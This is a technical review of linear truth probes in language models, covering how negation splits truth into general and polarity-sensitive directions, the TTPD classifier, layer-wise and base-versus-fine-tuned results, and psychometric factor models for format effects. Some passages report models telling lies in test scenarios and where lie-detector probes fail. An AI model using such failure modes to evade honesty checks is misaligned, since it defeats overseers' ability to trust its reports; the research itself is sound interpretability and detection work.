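Here μ is the mean activation of the set the statement belongs to, for example all the affirmative city statements. The general truth direction, t_G, and the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, are vectors of the same dimension as the activation. True statements lie further along t_G than false ones, whether or not they are negated. Along t_P, true statements lie further than false ones if they are affirmative, but the order reverses if they are negated.

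The last term is simpler than it looks. Since t = c × p and p² = 1,

t × p = c × p × p = c.

The name "polarity-sensitive direction" is a little misleading, because t_P represents whether the core proposition is true, regardless of whether the statement negates it. Apart from differences in the set means, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same position along t_P.

A toy example with two-dimensional activations shows how the reversal arises. Let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5), and let the set means be zero. The activation of the true affirmative statement minus that of the false one is then (2, 3), so a difference-in-means probe fitted on affirmative statements has the direction (1, 1.5).

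| Statement | t | c | Activation | Score along (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong, even though the first entry of the activation encodes the truth of all four statements. A probe's failure on negated statements is therefore not evidence that the model does not represent whether they are true. If t_P were (0, 0.5) instead, the fitted direction would be (1, 0.5), and the probe would rank the negated statements correctly, with the true one scoring 0.75 and the false one −0.75.

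In general, the true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P) if they are affirmative and by 2(t_G − t_P) if they are negated. How a probe fitted on affirmative statements ranks negated ones depends on the sign of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe ranks them correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, reverses them if t_P is longer, and can't separate them if the two are equally long. The angle between t_G and t_P doesn't matter. This result is exact only for difference-in-means probes, but logistic regression should behave similarly unless the activations are spread very unevenly.

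### Estimating the directions

Finding t_G and t_P requires true and false statements of both polarities. After centring the activations in each set, the researcher regresses them on two codes, t and c. In a balanced set this reduces to averaging. Multiplying each centred activation by its t and taking the mean gives t_G, and doing the same with c gives t_P. For the four activations above, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5), as expected. The calculation is the same as in the worked example with Paris, but applied to every entry of the activation instead of to one probe's score. For contrast pairs, the same regression works on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, and t_G is then the direction of correctness.

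Researchers centre the activations in different ways. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect models' trust and cooperation, subtracts the mean of each set. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) subtracts one overall mean. The choice makes no difference in a balanced set. But if most of the negated statements in the training data are true, the regression attributes to truth part of the difference in averages that remains between affirmative and negated statements after subtracting only the overall mean. The estimate of t_G then contains some of the direction that detects negation.

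Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this model, TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction), that deliberately uses the third direction. A logistic regression first finds the direction that best separates affirmative from negated statements. TTPD then reduces each activation to two numbers, its positions along t_G and the negation detector, and a second logistic regression predicts truth from them. Despite the "polarity direction" in its name, the classifier does not use t_P.

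The negation detector is useful because affirmative and negated statements may have different average positions along t_G, so that a single cutoff suits only one of the two groups. The detector lets the classifier use a different cutoff for each group. However, it shifts all negated statements by about the same amount, so it can't correct their ranking if t_G reverses it.

The term "polarity direction" has two meanings in the literature. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use it for the negation detector in their pseudocode for TTPD, while Vicidomini uses it for t_P. The negation detector carries p, while t_P carries c. A negation detector is easy to find. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* reports that probes in the middle layers identified a statement's polarity with perfect accuracy. A researcher who looks for t_P by fitting a classifier on affirmative against negated statements will get a direction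 that detects negation very well but does not carry c.

### How well TTPD works

Bürger and colleagues fitted TTPD to simple statements, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of such statements on topics absent from its training data. They also tested it on lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in 52 more realistic scenarios written by Pacchiardi and colleagues. TTPD classified 95 ± 2 per cent of these correctly, compared with 79 ± 8 for logistic regression and 73 ± 12 for CCS. Slides for the conference version give 93.8 ± 1.5 for TTPD.

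Later studies have found limits to this advantage. Kaiser and Enderby asked open-weight models whether they were sentient and used three classifiers, including TTPD, to look for signs that the models' denials were untruthful. Two thirds of the prompts used to train the classifiers included an instruction to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No".

Kaiser and Enderby found that logistic regression was substantially more accurate than TTPD on held-out questions of the same kind as the training data. This needn't conflict with the result on realistic lies, which were a different kind of data from what any of the classifiers had been trained on. A method that fits its training data less closely may transfer better.

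Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a probe of this family on models playing characters who contradict the facts. The probe scored about 0.6, close to chance, when it read the activation at the end of the statement, and 0.90 when it read the activation at the token that marks the end of the model's turn. So the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply to every kind of false output, and a probe may sometimes fail because it reads the wrong token, not because the model lacks a truth direction.

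### The two directions by layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the estimation at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of this variation and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking.

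These shares fit the probe results. In the early layers, t_P was longer than t_G, and probes trained on affirmative statements classified negated statements backwards. This reversal was absent in the middle layers, where t_G became the longer direction. The formula above predicts that the reversal ends roughly where the two lengths are equal.

By layer 4, the activations already distinguish "Paris" with "France" from "Paris" with "Australia", but the model has not yet combined this with the "not". The results of Poulis and colleagues support this reading, although they conclude that probes in the early layers mainly capture surface features such as sentence polarity. A probe that detected only negation would score all the negated statements about equally and have an AUROC near 0.5 among them. An AUROC near 0 requires information about which cities are in which countries, or at least about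 which names go together.

Vicidomini found the same pattern in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four versions of each fact (affirmative and negated, true and false). At layer 14, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The true-minus-false differences for the two polarities had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. If the two differences were about equally long, t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

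Vicidomini then mixed pairs of both polarities and, without labeling which pairs contained a negation, looked for the direction along which the true-minus-false differences were largest. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The method recovered the core proposition, because t_P was the longer direction at that layer. Vicidomini describes the result as recovering polarity without labels, but both statements in a pair have the same polarity, so polarity cancels in the difference. Taking the first principal component of contrast-pair differences over a mixture of affirmative and negated statements could produce the same result.

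### A stage of processing or a universal property?

Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues call the picture universal because they found it in models of several families and sizes, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B. These claims are partly about different things, since finding a structure at one layer in each of many models is little evidence about the other layers.

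Any four average activations, one for each combination of truth and polarity, can be written exactly as a constant plus a term each for t, c and p. The two-direction model will therefore fit the averages of any single data set at every layer of every language model, whatever the language model is doing, so this fit is not evidence for two directions. The two-direction model's testable claim is that the same t_G works for statements it was not fitted on. Bürger and colleagues support this claim by showing that their t_G transferred to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation. They concede that t_G could still be a combination of simpler features that would stop varying together under some untested change in the data.

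The layer results seem to me decisive against one reading of universality, on which t_G and t_P have fixed importance throughout a model.

These findings don't rule out the weaker reading that many models come to represent truth along a direction that works for both polarities. Bürger and colleagues probably saw the two directions in balance because of how they chose their layers. They picked the layer where the difference between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group, and Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks.

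Even in the later layers, a direction that handles negation may not handle other ways of making a statement true or false. At layer 25, probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted on affirmative city statements also worked on negated ones and on statements about two cities joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe fitted on lists of two cities also did poorly on lists of five, with an AUROC of 0.57. A probe fitted on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction.

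The variance shares come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the other three models in the study had at most 9 billion. All four were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether t_G overtakes t_P in base models, which have had no such training.

### Base models that ignore the negation

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on Marks and Tegmark's statements. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false and ended in "Answer:". Laubrock fitted a probe on affirmative statements at the prompt's last token, two thirds of the way through the layers, and applied it to negated ones. The table converts Laubrock's results from d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology, to AUROC. It also shows how well the models' own preference for "True" over "False" ranked the same negated statements.

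| Model | Version | Affirmative-trained probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Base | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the probe ranked the negated statements in reverse, but after supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations), a newly fitted probe ranked them correctly. Laubrock concludes that the "general truth direction" in these base models tracked whether the city and country matched, regardless of whether the statement contained "not". That phrase refers to the probe trained on affirmative statements, which is t_G + t_P in the notation used here. The result shows that t_P outweighed t_G in these base models, but t_G may still have been present.

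This complicates the idea of a stage that every model passes through. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G was ahead by the middle of the network, but in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus the reversal was still present two thirds of the way through. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 behaved differently, ranking the negated statements perfectly in their own answers, although Laubrock doesn't report the transferred probe's results for them.

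Laubrock's main conclusion is that the base models represented the truth of negated statements but did not use it in their answers, because probes fitted on negated statements reached an AUROC of 1 in every base model. But when every statement is negated, t is always −c, so a probe that reads the core proposition with its sign reversed also scores 1. Sets of only affirmative statements have the same weakness. Testing whether a base model has combined the fact with the negation would require fitting one probe on both polarities and evaluating it within each.

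Another of Laubrock's experiments suggests that in OLMo 2 the combination was at least partly missing. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model while the base model was reading a prompt. Copying only the activations over the statement's tokens, at layer 12, closed 82 per cent of the gap between the two models' answers, so the base model's later layers could evidently use a correct representation of the statement when they received one. In Apertus, copying the activations over the statement closed at most 23 per cent of the gap at any layer, whereas copying those after the statement closed 96 per cent at layer 10. OLMo 2 and Apertus therefore seem to handle negation at different places in the text, and a probe that reads the statement's full stop could give different results from one that reads the answer cue.

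Fine-tuning data may explain the improvement. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false in OLMo 2's fine-tuning mixture. This is only a correlation, since no one retrained the model without those examples.

### Changing the activations to see what follows

Probes show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* tests whether Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini use such information about negation by intervening on the models. The models receive an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and classify the claim as true, false or undetermined. The polarity of the assumption corresponds to c, because the assumption determines whether the claim's core proposition is true. The polarity of the claim is p, and the product of the two polarities, which the study calls relative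 polarity, is t, the truth of the claim given the assumption.

For each of these variables, the researchers searched for a 64-dimensional part of the activation that carries it. They then replaced that part with its counterpart from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as it should. If the part carries t, a replacement from a prompt with the opposite t should turn "true" into "false", while one from a prompt with the same t should change nothing, even if both polarities differ. The table gives the lowest percentage of correct outcomes across the control conditions.

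| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer token | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption polarity (c) | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Claim polarity (p) | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Relative polarity (t) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

All three variables had separate effects at the end of the claim, but only t could still be identified reliably at the answer token. Results for c and p were best in slightly earlier layers than results for t. This resembles what Poulis and colleagues found for stored facts, where t_P shrank as t_G grew. The results here also show that the models' answers depend on the product.

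The part that carried t did not depend on the word "not". The researchers found it using "did not", and it worked in at least 98.3 per cent of cases when they moved it to prompts with other forms, including "never" and "failed to". It also worked, though less reliably, on natural sentences from an existing inference dataset.

These results support the idea that models compute t from c and p, but they don't isolate a representation of truth. When the assumption and the claim describe the same event, t also determines whether the model should answer "true" or "false", and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. When the replacement came from a prompt where the two sentences described different events, the results were erratic. A replacement with the same t should have left the answer unchanged, but did so in at most 13.5 per cent of cases. The task also supplies its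 facts in the prompt, so the model never has to recall a fact such as where Paris is. Only three of the seven models the researchers first tried could do the task well, so the mechanism may be less common than the percentages suggest.

### Checks for a new probe

The easiest check is to compute the AUROC separately for affirmative and negated statements, using held-out facts. Together, the two values give a fairly good idea of what the probe detects.

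| AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated | What the probe mainly reads |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Statement truth |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The core proposition |
| Near 1 | Near 0.5 | Both, about equally |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither, though it may detect negation |

The core proposition can still have some influence even when both values are near 1, as the cell calculation showed, so the coefficients for t and c are worth reporting too. For a contrast-pair probe, the score to rank is the "Yes" score minus the "No" score.

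The check has to cover all layers, because a layer chosen using only affirmative statements may be one where the probe reverses negated ones. Vicidomini chose layer 14 this way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on affirmative statements is nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, so it gives almost no guidance on which layer to choose. Plotting the lengths of t_G and t_P across layers shows where one overtakes the other, and a layer well past that point is safer than one close to it. Laubrock's results are a reason to repeat the plot for each model version and token position, since a layer that works after fine-tuning may not work before it.

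A probe can pass and still make too many errors for practical use. *Social Priors* fitted t_G on Qwen3-32B and reported an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity. On 200 new statements in each of 15 models, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96. At a cutoff that misclassified 1 per cent of false statements as true, it correctly classified only half of the true ones in the median model.

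## Modelling format as a factor of its own

The cell calculation gives a probe's average preference for "Yes", but the preference may vary from fact to fact, just as some people agree much more readily than others. Psychologists usually use factor analysis to measure how much such differences contribute to the answers.

### What a factor is

Answers to related questions tend to vary together. For example, people who say they enjoy parties usually also say they like meeting strangers. The covariance of the answers to two questions measures this. The researcher calculates how far each respondent's answer to each question is from the average for that question, multiplies the respondent's two deviations, and averages these products over all respondents.

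A factor model explains the covariances by a variable that nobody observes, the factor:

answer = average for the item + loading × respondent's level on the factor + error.

An item's loading measures how strongly the item depends on the factor. If the factor has a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings.

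Three items are enough to work out the loadings. Suppose items 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.48, items 1 and 3 of 0.42, and items 2 and 3 of 0.56. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of items 2 and 3 and leaves the square of item 1's loading, 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36. Item 1 therefore has a loading of 0.6, item 2 of 0.8 and item 3 of 0.7. Loadings of −0.6, −0.8 and −0.7 would fit equally well, so the sign of a factor is arbitrary, like that of a CCS probe.

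With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings give the same covariances. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher chooses among them by a general rule, often one that favors solutions in which each item loads mainly on a single factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings in advance and checks whether the model still fits the covariances.

### A factor for agreement

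*Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items* (Billiet and McClendon, 2000) adds a factor for acquiescence that has the same loading on every item, with no items reverse-scored. A respondent high on this factor therefore agrees more with both "I enjoy parties" and "I would rather spend the evening alone".

Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman (2006), in *Random intercept item factor analysis*, arrive at an equivalent model from a different starting point. The ordinary factor model gives each item an intercept, the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait, and assumes that it is the same for everybody. Their model lets the intercept vary between people. For respondent j and item i,

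answer = μᵢ + ζⱼ + λᵢ × Tⱼ + error,

where μᵢ is the item's average, Tⱼ is the respondent's level of the trait and λᵢ is the item's loading on it. The new term, ζⱼ, is a personal shift that applies equally to all items. The model needs only one more number than before, the variance of ζ.

The model assumes that the shift is unrelated to the trait and that it affects every item equally. It also treats agreeing with everything and disagreeing with everything as opposite ends of one scale, as Plieninger and Heck (2018) point out in *A new model for Acquiescence*.

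The shift usually accounts for a small part of the answers. In *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, Aichholzer (2014) fitted an exploratory version to responses to two personality questionnaires from a random sample of the German population. The shift explained 2.8 per cent of the variance in the first questionnaire and 7.5 per cent in the second. Including it also brought the loadings closer to the five traits the questionnaires were designed to measure. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 for the first and from 0.73 to 0.90 for the second. Interviewers administered the first in person, while respondents filled in the second alone, which may explain part of the difference.

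### Why the model needs both keyings

Suppose that every item depends equally strongly on the trait, with a positive loading for items keyed towards it and a negative one for reversed items. Let L be the square of this loading and A the variance of the shift. The trait adds L to the covariance of two items with the same keying and −L to the covariance of two with opposite keying. The shift moves both answers in the same direction, so it adds A in either case:

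same keying: L + A

opposite keying: −L + A

If these covariances are 0.45 and −0.27, half their sum gives A = 0.09 and half their difference gives L = 0.36. The trait loading is then 0.6, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.3.

If all items are keyed in the same direction, the researcher knows only that L + A = 0.45. The trait might account for 0.36 of this, all of it or almost none, and adding more such items or more respondents would not show which. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, a study of a German questionnaire, therefore calls the model sensible only for scales with reverse-coded items.

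*SIREN* (Navarro-Gonzalez, Ferrando and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trait loadings should add up to zero. Equal numbers of the two kinds of item don't guarantee this. If two items have loadings of 0.7 and two reversed items have −0.5, the average of the four raw answers contains 0.1 times the trait as well as the tendency to agree, so subtracting that average would remove some of the trait too.

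The calculation also depends on the assumption that the trait and the shift are unrelated. Suppose sociable people are more inclined to agree, and let C be the trait loading multiplied by the covariance between sociability and the shift. Two positively keyed items then have a covariance of L + A + 2C, and two reversed items have a covariance of L + A − 2C. A large gap between these covariances may mean that the trait and the shift are related, but it may also arise because reversed items measure the trait less well.

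### How well the methods recover known loadings

Nobody knows the true loadings of a real questionnaire, so researchers test these methods on simulated respondents. Savalei and Falk (2014), in *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, compared three methods for balanced questionnaires that measure one trait. The first gave all items equal acquiescence loadings, the second used an exploratory analysis that let these loadings differ, and the third was ipsatization, which subtracts each respondent's average answer. The first method worked best overall and was robust when the true acquiescence loadings were unequal. Ignoring acquiescence also worked surprisingly well unless it was very strong.

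De la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, tested the first two approaches under less ideal conditions. They simulated questionnaires for two traits, with about two thirds of the items keyed positively. They varied the sample size, the number of items, the correlation between the traits and the strength of acquiescence across 486 conditions, with 20 samples each. In the poorly balanced conditions, the reversed items had trait loadings of 0.5 instead of 0.7. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated loadings.

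| Loadings | Equal acquiescence loadings | Free acquiescence loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, all conditions | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| Trait, poorly balanced | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Acquiescence, all conditions | 0.058 | 0.110 |
| Acquiescence, poorly balanced | 0.062 | 0.174 |

The true acquiescence loadings averaged 0.15 or 0.30, so an error of 0.174 makes an estimate nearly useless. The equal-loadings method was inaccurate mainly when acquiescence affected the two kinds of item differently. When the true acquiescence loadings differed by 0.2, its error for them rose to 0.104. An error of about 0.1 is expected, because the method gives every item the same loading, which will fall near the middle of the two true values. Its error for the trait loadings rose only from 0.036 to 0.048.

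Navarro-Gonzalez and colleagues propose a compromise that first estimates each item's acquiescence loading and then fits a confirmatory model to what is left. In their simulations, with 300 respondents and 20 items, the average error was 0.03 to 0.05 for trait loadings, which averaged 0.6, and 0.05 to 0.09 for acquiescence loadings, which averaged 0.2. They describe the simulated data as very favorable, since each item measured only one trait. Across all these studies, trait loadings are easier to recover than acquiescence loadings, which are small to begin with.

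### A better fit without better scores

Recovering loadings is different from recovering each person's level of the trait. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* simulated balanced questionnaires in which 40 per cent of respondents answered some items inconsistently. It then fitted models with and without a random intercept and correlated the resulting scores with the same respondents' scores before the inconsistencies. For acquiescence, the average correlation was 0.95 with either model, which is unsurprising because acquiescence largely cancels out of the total on a balanced scale.

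The results are more troubling for simulated careless respondents, who answered reversed items as if they were keyed positively. In the worst condition, where they did this for every reversed item, the model without a random intercept fitted very badly, with 0.51 on an index where at least 0.90 is acceptable. Adding the random intercept made the fit almost perfect, but the correlation with the original scores fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. Among the careless respondents alone, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01.

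A very sociable person who misses every "not" agrees with all the items, and a very unsociable one disagrees with all of them. The model attributes these answers to a strong tendency to agree in the first case and to disagree in the second. The careless respondents' actual sociability therefore ends up in the method factor, and the simulations found the resulting positive correlation between the two. A good fit shows that the model has accounted for the inconsistent answers, but not that its factors are labeled correctly.

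### One trait or two?

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar problem with Rosenberg's self-esteem scale. Five of its items are positive, such as "I feel that I have a number of good qualities", and five are negative, such as "At times, I think I am no good at all". The two groups tend to form separate factors. Some researchers conclude that positive and negative self-esteem are different traits, while others think the items measure one trait and the separate factors come from the wording.

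Covariances within the scale may not settle the question. In the example above, covariances of 0.45 and −0.27 gave one trait with L = 0.36 and a shift with A = 0.09. But two traits, one for each group of items, would produce the same covariances with no shift if their correlation were −0.27/0.45 = −0.6. If the shift is part of self-esteem, removing it as a method factor removes something the researcher wanted to measure.

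*Modeling Wording Effects* also applied the random intercept to data from 329 Chilean students and used their grades as an outside check, since grades contain no wording effects. For self-esteem, the random intercept improved the fit considerably, but self-esteem hardly predicted grades in either model. For conscientiousness, the random intercept predicted grades (standardised coefficient −0.145), so students who tended to agree with both kinds of item had somewhat lower grades. The random intercept evidently captured more than noise, but we cannot determine from grades whether it reflected part of conscientiousness, reading ability or something else.

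Clean factors can appear even when there is no trait to measure. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* asked people whether "gavagai", a made-up characteristic, can be changed. The answers formed two clear factors, one for each direction of wording, which correlated at 0.59. When the same items asked about intelligence, they formed a single factor. Wording seems to matter more when the items give respondents little content to judge.

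### Several traits and several methods

Measuring a second, unrelated trait helps show whether the shift is a general tendency to agree or part of self-esteem. A general tendency should also affect items about, say, orderliness, but there is no particular reason why part of self-esteem should. Billiet and McClendon therefore looked for one style factor behind at least two independent concepts, each with its own balanced set of items. *heritability of acquiescence bias and item keying response style* reports that their factor correlated at 0.90 with a simple count of agreements. This supports the calculation, but the count could reflect some of the same content as the factor.

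Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more general design in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares all the correlations. For example, people might rate their own sociability and orderliness, and a friend might rate them on both. The correlations in this table are invented.

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
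| Same trait | – | 0.55 (sociability), 0.50 (orderliness) |
| Different traits | 0.40 (self), 0.30 (friend) | 0.12, 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske required two methods of measuring the same trait to agree, and here they do, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.50. They also required these correlations to be higher than those between different traits, even when the same method measures both. If the two self-ratings had correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.40, a person's self-rating would have depended more on the method than on the trait. The gap between 0.40 and about 0.11 roughly shows how much self-ratings have in common just because they are self-ratings.

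The design assumes that the methods really differ. Two questionnaires with the same response options and the same keying would agree partly because they share a format, and in the matrix this agreement would look like evidence of a trait.

### Facts as respondents, formats as items

The factor model can be applied to probes by treating core propositions as respondents and formats as items. A format is one combination of template, polarity and answer word. This application is a proposal, and the numbers that illustrate it are invented.

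The easiest version uses d, the probe's "Yes" score minus its "No" score, which measures how strongly the probe favors "Yes". Each combination of template and polarity is an item, and d is the answer to it. Negated formats are the reversed items, because the right answer for a true core proposition is "Yes" in affirmative formats and "No" in negated ones. If a proposition has a high ζ, the probe tends to favor "Yes" both with and without "not".

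A preference for "Yes" that is the same for all propositions does not appear in ζ, because it raises the average d in every format without changing the covariances. The factor model therefore supplements the cell calculation but cannot replace it. Effects that raise the "Yes" and "No" scores equally do not appear in d. To study them, a researcher would have to keep the two answer words as separate items and add another factor.

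In the worked example, the probe had a coefficient of 1.0 for statement truth and 1.5 for the core proposition. Suppose it behaves the same way in two templates, and half of the core propositions are true. A proposition's truth value then moves d by 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 in either direction from the average in affirmative formats, but by only 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 in negated formats. Suppose also that propositions with the same truth value differ from one another, which adds the covariances in the third column.

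| Pair of formats | From truth value | From other differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both affirmative | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Both negated | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One of each | 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.10 | 1.35 |

The formats with the same polarity have an average covariance of 3.75. Applying the questionnaire formula to the totals gives L = (3.75 − 1.35)/2 = 1.20 and A = (3.75 + 1.35)/2 = 2.55. A, which is meant to measure acquiescence, makes up about two thirds of the shared variation, but 2.25 of its 2.55 comes from the core proposition, whose coefficient is 1.5 (1.5² = 2.25). Like the careless respondents' answers, this probe's scores partly fail to reflect "not", so the method factor includes whether Paris is in France.

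The model requires these two covariances to be equal, so the gap between 6.75 and 0.75 shows that the model is wrong here. The trait and the shift are closely related because both depend on c. A psychologist who found such a gap could only guess at its cause, but a researcher with truth labels can remove the effect of truth value directly. This is done separately for each format, by subtracting the average d of the true propositions from the d of each true proposition and doing the same for the false ones.

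The third column gives L = 0.20 and A = 0.30. Here L measures how much the strength of the probe's response to truth varies between propositions, perhaps because the model has learned some facts better than others. A measures how much the shift varies between propositions with the same truth value, and the shift's standard deviation is √0.30, or about 0.55. If the shift is entirely a preference for one answer word and is normally distributed, the probe would lean towards "No" for about 36 per cent of propositions, even though it leans towards "Yes" by 0.2 on average.

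The remaining shift could still reflect how strongly the model associates each city with its country, rather than a preference for an answer word. Comparing the true and false versions of the same fact helps to tell these explanations apart. If something about Paris makes the probe favor "Yes", the shift should be high for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia". If the association is unusually strong, the shift should be higher than average for the true version and lower than average for the false one. A positive correlation between the shifts for the two versions therefore suggests a preference for an answer word, and a negative correlation suggests association.

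The multitrait-multimethod design applies more directly. A researcher could take statements whose truth and sentiment are unrelated and score them with a truth probe and a sentiment probe, each in two quite different templates. The two truth scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a sentiment score. The direction that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA, which tracked sentiment, would presumably fail this test. Its scores might correlate well across templates, but they would correlate about as well with the sentiment scores.

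### Where the parallel breaks down

Unlike sociability, which comes in degrees, c has only two values. The covariance formulas still hold, because they require only variances, but standard tests of fit often assume normally distributed data, and two clusters of propositions are not normally distributed. More importantly, a single factor with loadings of 2.5 in affirmative formats and 0.5 in negated ones reproduces the truth-value column of the table exactly. An analysis without labels would therefore give no reason to separate statement truth from the core proposition. Adding and subtracting cell averages separates them more simply, and the factor model is useful mainly for the variation that remains afterwards.

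The number of formats may also be too small. One affirmative and one negated format provide a single covariance, which cannot determine both L and A. The software for the *SIREN* method requires at least three items per trait, and more are better. In the simulations by de la Fuente and Abad, scores estimated by the equal-loadings method correlated with the true scores at 0.89 with five items per trait and at 0.95 with twelve. In *Modeling Wording Effects*, the random intercept model often produced no solution when wording effects were weak and the questionnaires were shortest. Writing more templates is easy, but close paraphrases have similar errors, which would wrongly appear as a factor in the model. Templates that differ in structure as well as wording would provide better evidence.

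Finally, all the scores come from one probe on one language model. Hundreds of propositions can show precisely how that probe treats different facts, but they are still a sample of one for conclusions about language models in general. Lin lists treating dependent observations as independent among the common failures in psychological research on language models. Propositions about cities in the same country probably share some of their errors, so they should not be treated as independent either. Repeating the analysis on other models would show whether the factors recur, though comparing scores across models raises the question of measurement invariance.

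Statements about invented cities, like those in the "gavagai" study, would be a useful control. An invented city has no true country for the model to have learned, so a consistent shift across formats would have to come from the name, the country or the wording. If the probe's shift varied as much for invented cities as for real ones, it would probably have little to do with facts the model has learned.

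## Removing format from the activations

The cell calculation and the factor model measure how much format affects a probe's scores, but they do not change the probe. A researcher can correct for format by changing the activations before fitting the probe or by changing the fitting objective. The weaker corrections need no truth labels and little knowledge of the nuisance. The strongest needs a nuisance label for every training text, and on unbalanced data it can remove information about truth along with format.

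### Centring by template and answer word

CCS subtracts one mean from the "Yes" activations and another from the "No" activations. If the data set has several templates, each combination of template and answer word can have its own mean. The corrected activation is then

h − (mean of the training activations with the same template and answer word).

Five templates give ten means. The researcher wrote the texts and so already has all the information this takes.

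Afterwards, all ten groups have a mean of zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the groups have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower loss than a constant guess, for logistic loss or any other convex loss. It also proves that if the means differ, some linear classifier can. The guarantee covers only the texts used to compute the means.

Computing separate means for each template matters because templates can act like the planted words "Banana" and "Shed". If the researcher subtracts only one mean per answer word, the product of template and answer word remains in the activations, and an unsupervised probe may find it. Within a single template, this product is the answer word with a fixed sign, so subtracting that template's own "Yes" and "No" means removes it.

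Centring biases the scores of single texts when correct texts are more common with one answer word than with the other. Suppose the activation has a single entry, +1 for correct texts and −1 for incorrect ones, regardless of the answer word. If 80 per cent of the statements are true, the "Yes" texts have a mean of 0.6 and the "No" texts a mean of −0.6. After centring, a correct text has the value 0.4 if it ends in "Yes" and 1.6 if it ends in "No", so centring has introduced a bias towards "No". A probe that compares the two halves of a pair still gets the sign right (0.8 for a true statement, −3.2 for a false one).

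In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in image models' activations on hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the nuisance feature was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Subtracting the difference between the mean activations of images with and without a tube was meant to hide the tube, but it made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. When a small neural network was given the diagnosis along with the activations, its AUROC for detecting the tube rose by between 0.066 and 0.142, depending on the image model.

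### Clusters in place of known groups

Centring by group doesn't help with a distractor that the researcher hasn't noticed. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to find the groups automatically:

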